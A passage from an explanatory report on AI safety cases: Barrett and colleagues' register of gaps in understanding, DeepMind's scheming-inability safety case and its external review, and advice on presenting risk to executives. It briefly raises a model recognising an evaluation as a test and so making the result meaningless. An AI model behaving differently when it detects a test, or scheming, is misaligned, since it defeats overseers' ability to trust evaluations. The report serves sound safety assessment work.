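The team found serious defeaters that it could not resolve, so it restricted the agent to the product development team and proposed additional controls. The company would now decide whether to invest in those controls and gather more evidence, rather than whether to deploy the agent. The team made these changes without calculating confidence or assessing the residual risk. The defeaters helped it find a safer decision, but nobody can check how that decision would have turned out because the company was fictional.

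The method also asks decision-makers to keep a register of what they do not understand, as a counterpart to a safety case's list of defeaters and residual doubts. They grade their understanding of each item as none, its role only, partial or full. They then judge separately whether the decision depends on understanding it. Barrett and colleagues give two examples:

| Item | Understanding | Does the decision depend on understanding it? | What to do |
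|---|---|---|---|
| How an evaluation works internally | Its role only | No, only its result matters | Record the gap and take no action |
| An assumption behind a simplified model | Partial | Yes | Resolve it, justify relying on someone else's understanding, or do not decide |

Unlike a count of open doubts, the register separates gaps that could change the decision from those that could not. Its weakness is that people have to judge the importance of things they do not understand. In the first example, the result of the evaluation may mean very little if the model could recognise the evaluation as a test. An executive would need to know something about how the evaluation works to see this, and may otherwise think that only the result matters.

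Barrett and colleagues designed exercises to reveal such mistakes. In one, decision-makers defend the case without help from AI, and in another they respond to a plausible but flawed argument written by AI. The team did not test whether these exercises work.

### What developers and reviewers publish

DeepMind's safety case lists objections but gives no probability for its top claim. Its wording also varies, so a reader cannot tell how much doubt DeepMind meant to leave. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, DeepMind describes the model as "almost certainly incapable" of the harm in the abstract, but writes that it "could not" cause the harm in the argument diagram.

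The reviewers nevertheless found DeepMind more open about its argument and possible defeaters than most developers that publish reasons for thinking a model safe to deploy. The closest work they knew of was by METR, which evaluates AI models and reviewed risk reports from Anthropic in October 2025 and March 2026.

Barrett and colleagues found that frontier AI developers do not currently provide safety cases that companies building products on their models could use as components of their own safety cases. A robot manufacturer would therefore have to make assumptions about the model or design its own controls as if the model could not be trusted.

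In their cyberattack trial, Barrett and colleagues recommend showing executives a chart of evidence quality, argument quality, expert agreement and numerical confidence. They deliberately gave their example low numerical confidence, as they would expect for a realistic cyber safety case, so that an executive would ask why. They also advise developers to describe a risk as a 10% chance of harm instead of a 90% chance of safety, because the second wording can encourage people to take more risk.
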